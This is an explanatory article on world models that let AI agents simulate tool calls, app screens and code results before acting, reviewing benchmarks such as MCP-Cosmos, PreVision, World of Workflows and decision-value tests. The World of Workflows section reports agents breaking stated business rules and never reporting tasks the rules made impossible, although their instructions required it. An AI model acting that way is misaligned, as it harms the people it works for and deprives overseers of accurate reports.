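### Planning tool calls with MCP-Cosmos

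Many copilots send requests directly to other software instead of clicking through programs. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI models and tools. A company with an order system can run an MCP server that lists the available tools and the parameters each one needs. An agent sends the server a tool call, such as a product search for "512 GB disk", and receives a reply. The agent can use a calendar or map service in the same way.

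Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, add a world model to this process, which then has two phases:

1. The planner proposes a tool call, the world model writes a simulated reply, and the planner uses that reply to propose the next call. This continues until the plan looks complete or reaches a step limit.
2. The agent selects a final plan from the simulated calls, makes the real calls, and writes its answer from the real replies.

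The simulated reply can be a summary of the likely outcome or an example with invented data.

The design lets the agent revise its plan if a real call fails, but Ganapavarapu and Patel left this out of their tests because it was expensive. They therefore tested offline planning, which Gu and colleagues considered hopeless for websites. It has an obvious weakness with tools too. If the agent must search for a disk and then request a delivery quote for it, the second call needs the product number from the first reply, and a simulated search can only invent one.

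The tests used 24 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark that connects agents to live MCP servers. Each task needed tools from two or three servers, and another language model, o4-mini, graded the results. The plain agent used the reactive method ReAct. One simulating agent, Plan-Exec, built a single plan, while another, SPIRAL, searched over plans with Monte Carlo tree search. A selection of the results, with scores out of 100:

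| Planner | Agent | World model | Request fulfilled | Parameters correct | Overall | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | ReAct | None | 46.8 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plan-Exec | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 42.4 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SPIRAL | gpt-oss-120b | 32.8 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ReAct | None | 66.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
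| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plan-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 41.8 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SPIRAL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 38.1 | 1.8 |

With the weaker planner, gpt-oss-120b, simulation raised the best overall score from 36.1 to 44.8. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, ReAct, the agent without a world model, did best. Every real call in a simulated plan ran without an error, compared with 78% to 84% of ReAct's calls. But ReAct, which learns from the real replies to its calls, fulfilled more of the user's request with either planner.

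Ganapavarapu and Patel respond that the benchmark's scores neglect efficiency, and they propose a measure called Execution Quality:

EQ = ½ × [success rate of calls + 100 × (c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min)]

Here c is the agent's average number of calls per task, and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest averages in the experiment. When the overall score includes this measure, the best simulating agent beats ReAct with Claude as well, by 61.5 to 52.9.

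Failed and redundant calls are wasteful, but the measure also rewards agents for giving up early. SPIRAL with a third world model, Arctic-AWM-4B, scored a perfect 100 with the Claude planner by making 1.12 calls per task. Since the tasks need at least two servers, most of those runs can't have used all the tools they needed. Arctic-AWM-4B was also a strange choice of simulator, because the *Agent World Model* project trained it to use tools in synthetic environments rather than to imitate their replies.

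Fewer calls also didn't mean less computation. With gpt-oss-120b, ReAct used about 50,000 tokens per task, while the simulating agents used between 83,000 and 302,000. Dividing each agent's total tokens by its average per task gives 24 tasks for ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, but only nine for the Plan-Exec agent in the second row and eight for the one in the fifth. If the scores come from the same runs, the agents were tested on different sets of tasks.

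Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work. This is a large gap, because the case for simulation is strongest before a call such as "create order", especially if the agent can't reverse it.

A prediction can't replace checking what happened. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) runs each of these tasks twice, once where the agent's first call took effect and once where it didn't. An agent that always retries or never retries fails one of the two runs, and only an agent that checks whether the call worked before acting passes both. A world model that confidently predicts either outcome would be wrong half the time.

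### PreVision and the finished program

Code gives an agent even less feedback. Yu (2026) points out in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation* that an edit returns the same confirmation whether or not it fixes the bug. Suppose a shop's checkout adds the $9 delivery charge twice, and a coding agent changes the line it thinks is responsible. The editor returns "File updated" even if the bug remains, so a world model trained to predict the next observation could be right every time by predicting that message.

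Running tests helps, but the tests available to the agent can give different results from the official ones used to judge the repair. The agent's own test might show the right total for an order of one disk, while an official test with an order of two still shows a double charge.

Yu therefore proposes predicting the state of the product, meaning whether the code passes the official tests and how the program behaves when it runs on screen. During training, the method, PreVision, adds forecasts of the product to the agent's written reasoning at important decision points. These forecasts have already been checked against the real outcome. The agent learns to write such forecasts itself and to act on them. In the delivery example, it might predict that its edit will still fail for an order with two items, and look for the second place where the code adds the charge.

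Yu tested PreVision on ProWM-Bench, which uses the same tasks from real code repositories to measure how well a model repairs software and how well it predicts the result. Compared with agent-only training, in which the model learned to do the tasks without the forecasts, PreVision raised the share of successful attempts by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-MM and by 7.7 points on a combination of SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. Its predictions also became more accurate.

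This comparison is better than the one for Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up, which compared the trained agent only with an earlier version of itself. Both agents in this comparison had trained on the tasks, so the forecasts are a more likely cause of the gain. It provides less evidence about lookahead with a separate simulator, because the forecast is part of the agent's reasoning, as in SR²AM.

*ANTE* (2026) uses a related method to predict nearer-term outcomes. Before each action, the agent writes one sentence about the state of the work, predicts whether its next check will pass and whether the command will run without errors, and decides whether to trust that prediction. It then runs the command, which shows whether the prediction was right. Because these predictions are easy to verify, they make good training material, but they can miss problems that the agent's own tests miss.

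### What a useful prediction contains

Being able to predict a program's behaviour isn't enough to make an agent good at repairing it. Meta trained its Code World Model partly on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of running Python programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version, in which training on traces raised accuracy at predicting a program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

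One explanation is that repairs depend on facts other than what a short function returns, such as which of 400 files contains the bug. PreVision's forecasts may have helped more because they concern the outcome the agent is trying to achieve. Such forecasts can also be very short, such as "The official tests will fail," whereas an Office world model has to predict a whole screen.

The most useful thing to predict about a click in an Office program is usually how it changes what the agent can do next, for example by opening a menu or dialog. Guan and colleagues conclude that this matters more than drawing each icon correctly, partly because their pictures helped agents more than those from GPT-Image-1.5, a general image generator from OpenAI. For edits to the document itself, however, the agent needs to know what the file contains, much of which doesn't appear in any screenshot.

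An agent that calls tools needs to know how one system affects another. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop whose records show payment before every shipment. Payment might authorize the shipment directly or only through the stock system, or a hidden rule might trigger both. All three would produce the same records, but the result of an agent starting a shipment itself would differ. Song and Cai prove that a model trained only on such records can keep mispredicting the results of such actions, however much data it has. In their tests, causal information helped most when the tdescriptions of the tools listed their preconditions and effects.

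An agent can also predict the results of only some actions. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent actually reads and edits files, which takes almost no resources. A language model predicts only the results of running code and tests, because setting up a project so that its tests run can be resource-intensive. In *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair*, a system called WorldRepair uses Meta's model to predict test results and rank candidate repairs without running them.

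The savings depend on how often the predictions are right. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* tested how well models predict test outcomes, errors, memory use and running time for real software projects, and even the leading models did only modestly well. A coding agent that can run the official tests should still run them before it reports a bug as fixed.

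## Why accurate world models of software are hard to build

Software is hard to predict, even though it is largely deterministic, because a world model almost never has the whole state. It has one screen or tool reply and some knowledge of similar programs from its training. In a longer rollout, its own earlier predictions take the place of real screens and replies. More training data fixes some of the resulting errors but not others, such as a wrong guess at a stock count that the page doesn't show.

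### Hidden state and hidden rules

Permissions, like stock levels, can be invisible. An office system can show a "Delete" button to an employee who isn't allowed to use it. A world model that can't see the permissions can only predict the likelier outcome, which is usually that the click works.

Business software also has rules that its screens don't show. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a practice version of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support tickets and staff accounts. The practice version has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, small programs that run automatically when a record changes.

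Suppose an employee already holds three pieces of equipment and an agent assigns two more. The fourth item triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only that its tool calls succeeded.

To measure prediction, Gupta and colleagues gave three models up to five tool calls and asked for every database change that would follow. The score was the overlap between the predicted and real changes:

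overlap = |predicted ∩ real| / |predicted ∪ real|

If a call causes ten changes and the model predicts two, one of them correctly, the score is 1/11, or 9%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. Two of the three predicted far too few changes, understandably, since a single update request in one of the paper's examples caused 88 changes in four tables.

The three models had descriptions of the tables and tools and some examples, but not the workflows, so they could not have inferred company-specific rules, such as one that lowers a clearance at the fourth laptop. On user accounts, where general knowledge of such systems helps a lot, all three scored above 50%. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that language models don't simulate the system at all and merely produce plausible completions.

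The more worrying results come from 50 longer tasks, in which agents had to reach a goal without breaking a stated rule. Half of the experiment gave the agents only the ordinary tool replies. The other half added an audit log, which lists every database change after each action. These are success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Goal reached, replies only | Also broke no rule | Goal reached, with logs | Also broke no rule |
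|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

The sevenfold rise in success that the paper highlights comes from GPT-5.1, which went from completing one task without a violation to completing seven. All of these models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better with the logs, but without the logs even a better model would lack the facts. The logs also did not correct poor reasoning. None of the agents recognized the tasks that the rules made impossible, although their instructions told them to report such cases.

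### Content that no model can know in advance

Any decent world model can predict that a search for "512 GB disk" will lead to a page of disks. But the shop's database determines which disks appear, their prices and their order, so a model that fills in the page has to make these details up.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, show how much this matters by comparing environments where it happens with ones where it doesn't. They trained small language models to predict the next response in five text environments, mostly from recordings of GPT-4o at work. They measured how often the prediction was exactly right, and then let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

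CR = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of agents acting in the real environment

A ratio of 1 means that the agents lost nothing by working in the simulator. These are the results for a world model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with the ratio averaged over seven agents:

| Environment | Content | Exactly right | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
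| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 48.9% | single calls only |

The household and science simulators had a large advantage because the researchers gave them a full description of the starting state. When that description includes the contents of a closed drawer, it is easy to predict what the agent will find there. The simulators' near-perfect scores show how well a language model can learn the rules of a small, fully described world, but not how well it would predict the behavior of a live shop.

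As the amount of data grew, the simulators' accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded sessions in the three structured environments and at around 70,000 in WebShop, the shopping environment. On StableToolBench, which covers tool use, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

WebShop's drift came mainly from the search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulated sessions with real search results, the GPT-4o agent's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This is encouraging for planners, because running a search on a real shop takes little effort and does no harm. But search results go out of date and contain only what the shop chooses to show.

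### Sites that change after training

A world model learns how a site worked when its training data was recorded. For example, many WebArena tasks run on version 15.7 of GitLab, a site where programmers store and edit code. According to *SKILL.nb* (2026), version 16.0 introduced new navigation and a different default editor for changes to several files, and version 16.11 redesigned the project overview page. A model trained on version 15.7 would still predict menus that no longer exist.

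The changes are larger over longer periods. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on versions of the same sites styled after different years. Depending on the version, its shop averages from about 4 to 35 buttons, links and other controls per page, whereas its encyclopedia's average ranges only from 329 to 398.

A website's content changes faster than its layout. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 tasks on live sites. In 13 of them, the reference answer did not match the site, either because the data had been updated or because the site defined the quantity differently. A world model trained on the same pages would have learned the same outdated answers.

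All three works studied agents and websites, but none measured how quickly a world model loses accuracy. The loss may be modest when a change is visible on the current page, such as a moved button, because the model takes that page as input before predicting the next one. The current page doesn't show changes to pages the agent hasn't reached yet, or a new rule about returns.

### Unfamiliar programs and unfamiliar actions

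Language models have good knowledge of common programs but rely on analogy for the rest. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a screenshot copied from the desktop into a document at the cursor. An agent relying on general knowledge loses the cursor's position along the way and gets stuck, while one that has read the program's tutorial uses the "Insert Image" command, which leaves the cursor where it was.

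They tested three models, all now old, on short and long predictions. When asked which of two pages would follow an action, the models were right 77% to 86% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81%, but it was one of four models that averaged barely better than chance in Chae and colleagues' version of this test, so the result evidently depends a lot on how researchers pick and present the pages. When asked to write a complete plan, the models produced one that agreed with the program's documentation only 50% to 65% of the time. The faulty plans were typically sensible-sounding sequences of steps that the program doesn't support.

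When the models could read the relevant tutorial, agreement rose to between 85% and 95%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the judge compared each plan with that same documentation.

A simulator may also have to predict the results of actions unlike those in its training data. The simulators in *From Word to World* were trained mostly on GPT-4o's sessions and were less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions GPT-4o would not have taken. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents instead raised that ratio to 0.81, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. Planners need this broader coverage because they have to predict the results of poor actions in order to reject them.

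### How errors build up

A rollout is right all the way through only if every step is. If each step is right with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, the probability for n steps is

P(all n right) = pⁿ

If a world model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three steps all right 73% of the time and ten steps all right 35% of the time. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy per step. A planner that compares three candidates over three steps relies on nine predictions, and at the same 90% accuracy, all nine are right only 39% of the time.

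The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose a world model predicts every page correctly in 90% of shops and gets every page wrong in the other 10%. Its accuracy per step is 90%, and its ten-step rollouts are also right 90% of the time, not the 35% expected if errors were independent. However, repeating a simulation doesn't help in the shops the model gets wrong. If it hasn't learned about the $9 delivery charge, four samples may all contain the same mistake.

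Most accuracy figures come from tests in which each prediction starts from a real page. In a rollout, the second prediction starts from the first, which leaves out much of the real page's content even when it is correct. Li and colleagues report in their survey that short descriptions of how the page changes work well for choosing the next action but lose accuracy fastest when WebDreamer looks further ahead. This makes sense because "the cart now holds one item" provides little information for predicting the checkout page.

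The ranking test that Gu and colleagues used to choose between versions of Dreamer-7B allows a rough check of the formula. With GPT-4o's predictions, the right action scored at least as high as the wrong ones in 81% of the 141 situations, but it did so in every situation in only 52% of the 44 tasks. There were about 3.2 situations per task, and 0.81 to the power of 3.2 is 51%, so the mistakes were distributed roughly as if they were independent. However, every prediction in this test started from a real page, so one mistake couldn't cause the next.

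For real rollouts, Gu and colleagues ran WebDreamer with different horizons on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web:

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 26% |
| WebDreamer, one step ahead | 37% |
| WebDreamer, two steps ahead | 32% |
| WebDreamer, three steps ahead | 32% |

The drop of five tasks could be luck, but a deeper search that takes more computation and doesn't help is still a disappointment. Gu and colleagues trace most of the drop to the simulated actions. After predicting a page, GPT-4o tended to propose a next action that would advance the task even if the predicted page offered no such action. A rollout that starts with a click on "Office Products" can then arrive at the right disk just as easily as one that starts with "Electronics". All the candidates therefore look fairly good, and the evaluator has little basis for choosing between them.

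Even with better page predictions, the planner would have to check each imagined action against the predicted page to avoid this problem. That is difficult if the prediction is a two-sentence summary with no list of buttons.

### Whether a simulated session stays consistent

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CC*, tested what happens when world models for Android apps have to work from their own predictions for a whole session. In the first part, each model began with a real screen from one of 500 recorded sessions and predicted the result of each recorded action in turn, without seeing another real screen. The main score was the share of the recorded actions that the simulated screens could support, counting from the start until one became impossible. In the second part, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to complete 200 tasks in the simulated apps, and the score was how many of the task's milestones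 it reached in order. Some of the results, all out of 100:

| World model | Usable-looking screens | Recorded actions supported | Milestones reached by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with history | 99.4 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with history | 99.6 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Code2World, with history | 96.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| gWorld, 32B, with history | 95.0 | 3.6 | 24.4 |
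| Flux.2-dev | 94.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the screens looked usable at first, but in the recorded sessions nearly all soon became unusable. Flux.2-dev, an image generator, drew convincing screens that had almost nothing to do with the action. Code2World had scored 94.3 for following the action in its own one-step tests, but in these rollouts it scored 35.4 without history and 49.1 with it. The drop is large, though its exact size is uncertain because the tests use different apps and judges.

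The low scores in the middle column probably exaggerate the problem. If a recorded action taps a particular search result, a simulator that invented different results will fail at that step, even if its simulated app behaves sensibly. An agent that can react to the invented screen gets further, as the last column shows. GPT-5.5's lead in that column warrants some caution because GPT-5.5 served as the simulator, the agent and the judge.

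"History" means that the model also saw up to three earlier screens and actions. It raised GPT-5.5's milestone score from 51.2 to 70.9. On the recorded sessions, it raised Code2World's score for remembering the state of the app from 21.7 to 38.0, but the share of supported actions rose only from 9.1 to 9.5. Fu and colleagues inspected such rollouts by hand and found that they often looked continuous but contained the wrong item, an old search query or an unsaved setting. The AI judges tended to miss these errors.

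They also sorted 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by main cause. In 42%, the cause was missing knowledge of how the app or Android behaves, such as what an app shows when it opens. A longer memory won't fix these failures. In 33%, a small early error grew as the model built on it. The other 25% were inconsistencies, such as a bookmark that disappeared or a home screen whose icons changed between visits.

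### Tutorials as a source of missing knowledge

R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, supplies the missing knowledge from manuals. Mei and colleagues collected help pages for programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GitLab, along with articles from wikiHow, and cut them into more than 30,000 passages. The agent uses them as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the user's request as a clear question, so that "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about copying a repository in GitLab.
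2. A search finds passages with a similar meaning, and the language model ranks them by how useful they are for the task.
3. For each candidate action, the world model reads the best five passages and writes out several future states in one stretch of reasoning instead of many separate calls.
4. The evaluator ranks the rollouts against each other, also with the passages at hand, instead of giving each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

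These are the original success rates in per cent:

| Test | Language model | Reactive | Tutorials without simulation | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
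| WebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

R-WoM has the highest score in every row, but Mei and colleagues chose these tasks because they had tutorials, and fewer than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks did. For the others, they had a language model write tutorials from about 2,000 recordings of other tasks. With these tutorials and Claude Sonnet 4.5, R-WoM had a success rate of 49.3%, compared with 45.8% for the reactive agent, a much smaller gain.

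Some of the benefit comes from R-WoM's scoring method rather than the tutorials. When R-WoM used WebDreamer's three-value scoring instead, its success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the OSWorld tasks fell by 2.6 points, more than a third of its lead over WebDreamer.

Tutorials made longer rollouts more useful. In these tests, WebDreamer stopped improving after two steps, while R-WoM did best at about three and then declined. R-WoM also used about a third as many tokens as WebDreamer. A version that simulated only when the agent was unsure ran about 80% fewer simulations and lowered performance by little more than a point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

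A manual explains how a program works for everybody, so it won't contain a company's rule about equipment, the contents of a user's spreadsheet or today's delivery charge. This fits R-WoM's failures on OSWorld, more than three quarters of which were on tasks that changed the content of a file or program. For example, when asked to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays, it retrieved a passage on how to format dates. Manuals also go out of date, though updating one is easier than retraining a model.

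### Supplying the real state

When the missing fact is in a database, the direct remedy is to give the world model access to that database, as Zuo and colleagues did with Qwen-AgentWorld's simulated tools. In their survey, Li and colleagues consider the underlying problem unsolved for simulators that write free text, which drift from reality as the agent reaches states unlike those the simulators were trained on.

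A web agent can't see the audit logs of a website that belongs to someone else. A company can give its own copilot access to its logs, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these are slow and expensive to produce and often require special permissions. The logs also arrive after the action, too late to stop it. However, the world model can learn the company's rules over time if the system compares each prediction with the log and uses the difference to correct the model.

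Gupta and colleagues also suggest that agents run small experiments to discover hidden rules. This is a good idea in a practice system, but assigning a fourth laptop in the live system to see what happens is the kind of mistake the world model should prevent.

### Measuring the errors that matter

No world model will predict every detail of a live site, and a planner doesn't need it to. Suppose two models predict the final price of two disks, including delivery:

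| | First disk | Second disk | Average error | Disk chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real price | $40 | $36 | | Second |
| Model A | $31 | $36 | $4.50 | First |
| Model B | $45 | $41 | $5.00 | Second |

Model A is the more accurate one. It even gets one price exactly right, and it buys the wrong disk. Model B is wrong about both prices by the same amount, so the comparison comes out right. The loss that counts is

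loss = V(a*) − V(â)

where a* is the best of the candidate actions, â is the one the planner picks using its predictions, and V is the real value of the result. Model A's loss is $4 and Model B's is zero.

Common fidelity scores don't capture how much an error matters. The exact-match score in *World of Workflows* counts "0" instead of "False" as a mistake, just like a missed change of clearance. AgentWorldBench, the benchmark for Qwen-AgentWorld, scores five qualities, including format and realism. Chu and colleagues argue that a world model is valuable for the decisions it makes possible, and that evaluations should be built around those decisions.

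Gu and colleagues' ranking test is one attempt. It scores a world model by the share of tasks in which the model ranks every right action at least level with the best. Across the models tried on both this test and Mind2Web-Live, the score had a correlation of 0.85 with success on Mind2Web-Live. That is promising for a test that needs so few resources, but it involved few models and only 44 tasks. The result of such a test also depends on what the user wants. For example, a model that ignores colours can help find the cheapest printer but not a white one.

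A flawed world model can still improve a decision if it correctly predicts the outcome that decision depends on. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and proceed only if the world model predicted success. All seven agents did better, even though the world model mispredicted about a fifth of WebShop's responses. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. Allowing up to fifty checks helped GPT-4o further but cut Claude's gain to one percentage point. The experiment didn't include agents that reconsidered the purchase without a prediction, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering. WebShop was also a favourable case, because it doesn't involve declined cards or duplicate orders. Success means having chosen the right product, and most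 of the information needed to judge that is already on the page.

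## Whether simulated outcomes improve the choice of action

Unlike a reactive agent, a lookahead planner predicts what its actions would do and compares several actions before choosing one. If it completes more tasks, either difference could be the reason. For example, comparing "Add the $31 disk to the cart" with "Open the $31 disk's product page" might reveal that the delivery charge is unknown, even without simulating either action.

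Simulation makes every step slower. If most of the gain comes from the evaluator, a developer could leave out the world model to save time and lose very little performance.

### WebDreamer without its simulation

Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the world model from WebDreamer. The proposer still suggested several actions, but the evaluator scored each action directly instead of scoring its predicted outcome. These are the success rates on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks:

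| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reactive | 21.1% |
| Evaluator without simulation | 22.8% |
| WebDreamer without the filter for irrelevant actions | 27.2% |
| WebDreamer | 29.8% |

The evaluator without simulation solved two more tasks than the reactive agent, and WebDreamer solved eight more than the evaluator. Gu and colleagues conclude that simulation plays a crucial role. This is the right experiment to test that, but the evidence is thin because the percentages correspond to only 114 tasks. In the paper's main results for the shopping site, WebDreamer scored 26.3%, which is four tasks fewer than in this experiment.

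The version without simulation was also at a disadvantage because a single click rarely completes a shopping task. On WebDreamer's three-value scale, most sensible actions would therefore get the same score of 0.5, and the evaluator would have little basis for choosing between them. In the similar test by Chae and colleagues, predictions added only four points.

### Decision value

A fair test needs an evaluator that has learned to judge actions without predictions. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, build one, and they define the decision value of a world model W as

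DV(W | E) = M(E′, W) − M(E)

M measures how well the agent chooses, such as the share of correct choices. E is a direct evaluator, which scores an action from the user's goal, the current screen and the action. E′ is an evaluator with the same training that also sees the next screen predicted by the world model W. If E chooses correctly in 50 of 100 cases and E′ in 52, the decision value is the difference of two percentage points, even if E′ beats a reactive agent by much more. The result depends on the evaluator as well as the world model, so predictions that improve a poor evaluator's choices can fail to improve a good one's.

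Tang and colleagues first tested how much the evaluator matters when the predictions stay the same. They used 3,000 steps from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded sessions in Android apps. For each step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed up to three actions, and Code2World predicted the screen that would follow each one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most confident action matched the recorded one in 43.8% of the steps. At least one of its candidates matched in 56.1%, the most any evaluator could achieve by choosing among them.

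| Evaluator reading the predictions | Change in correct choices, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, predictions converted to plain text | +1.2 |

The same predictions made one evaluator worse and two better. Converting them to plain text halved the gain for Opus 4.8. Opus replaced the proposer's choice in 797 steps. By a rough calculation from the paper's totals, about 220 of these changes corrected a mistake and about 145 introduced one, so its gain was the difference between the two. Tang and colleagues looked for a signal, such as the world model's confidence in its prediction, that could distinguish corrections from new mistakes before the agent acts, but found none that was reliable.

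### The same evaluator with and without predictions

Tang and colleagues call their direct evaluator Direct Action Ranking, or DAR. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that outputs a single score for each candidate action. It learned from about 26,000 recorded steps, with the candidates labelled according to whether they matched the recorded action. In training it minimized

L = L_rank + 0.5 × L_match

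L_rank rewards the evaluator for scoring the right candidate above the others on the same screen. If one candidate is right and has score e⁺, then

L_rank = −log [ exp(e⁺) / Σ exp(eⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0. If the right one scores 2, the loss is 0.41, and if it scores 0, the loss is 2.41. L_match judges each candidate separately by how well its score predicts whether it is right, so the evaluator also learns from screens where every candidate is wrong.

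The researchers then trained a second evaluator with the same starting model, candidates, labels and loss, but added Code2World's predicted screen to its input. They did this for candidates from two proposers and compared the evaluators by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect evaluator scores 1.

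The proposer's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.775. DAR raised this to 0.957, or to 0.946 when trained on the other proposer's candidates. Adding the predicted screens changed the AUROC by −0.0003 with one set of candidates and +0.0005 with the other. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a change of more than 0.004 in either direction.

This result is less surprising given that a world model makes its prediction from the current screen and the action, both of which the evaluator already has. The prediction therefore adds no new facts about the particular shop or app. It can help only by supplying general knowledge the evaluator lacks or by spelling out a consequence the evaluator would otherwise miss. An evaluator trained on 26,000 examples of right and wrong actions needs this help much less.

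AUROC is an imperfect measure of choice, however, because it compares actions from different screens, while an agent only chooses between actions on the same one. Two evaluators can have the same AUROC and choose differently, as in this invented example with two screens:

| | Screen 1, right action | Screen 1, wrong action | Screen 2, right action | Screen 2, wrong action | AUROC | Correct choices |
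|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 of 2 |
| Evaluator B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 |

Tang and colleagues saw something similar in their tests, where one version of DAR had a slightly higher AUROC than another but completed fewer tasks. They accept that their comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from predictions over whole tasks. Measuring that benefit would require running both trained evaluators in live apps, and they ran only the one without predictions.

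### Direct Action Ranking on whole tasks

Tang and colleagues did compare DAR with ordinary lookahead on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld. Lookahead used Code2World's predictions, scored either by a separate evaluator or by the proposer itself. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

| Proposer | Most confident action | Lookahead, separate evaluator | Lookahead, proposer as evaluator | DAR |
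|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.1 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 46.6 |

DAR did best with all three proposers, although it hadn't been trained on candidates from any of them. Its smallest lead over lookahead, 4.3 points, is only just statistically significant, and the paper doesn't correct for making nine such comparisons. Replacing Code2World with gWorld, which also predicts screens as code, changed the lookahead scores by −0.5 to +4.3 points, and DAR still scored higher.

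After learning from just 2,000 recorded steps, DAR improved the choice of action on AndroidControl by 3.8 points, more than Claude Opus 4.8 gained from reading predictions. These results can help a developer decide where to spend effort, but they don't measure decision value, because DAR had learned from recorded steps and the lookahead evaluators had only a prompt.

DAR, a trained evaluator, outperformed lookahead on 14 Korean-language apps it had never seen, even though a world model's general knowledge might be expected to help more on unfamiliar apps. DAR's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the proposer, while lookahead's was between 0.58 and 0.69. The proposer's own confidence also did better than lookahead in every case, so the predictions did more harm than good here.

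Lookahead had its one clear win on MiniWob's short web exercises. Tang and colleagues trained a separate version of DAR for the web, using recordings from Mind2Web, and tested it on 98 of the exercises. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Proposer | Method | Date exercises | Text exercises | Form exercises | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Most confident action | 85 | 26 | 10 | 28.5 |
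| Qwen3-VL-8B | Lookahead, separate evaluator | 0 | 48 | 32 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DAR | 18 | 27 | 18 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Most confident action | 90 | 45 | 32 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Lookahead, separate evaluator | 0 | 51 | 40 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | DAR | 62 | 42 | 34 | 44.4 |

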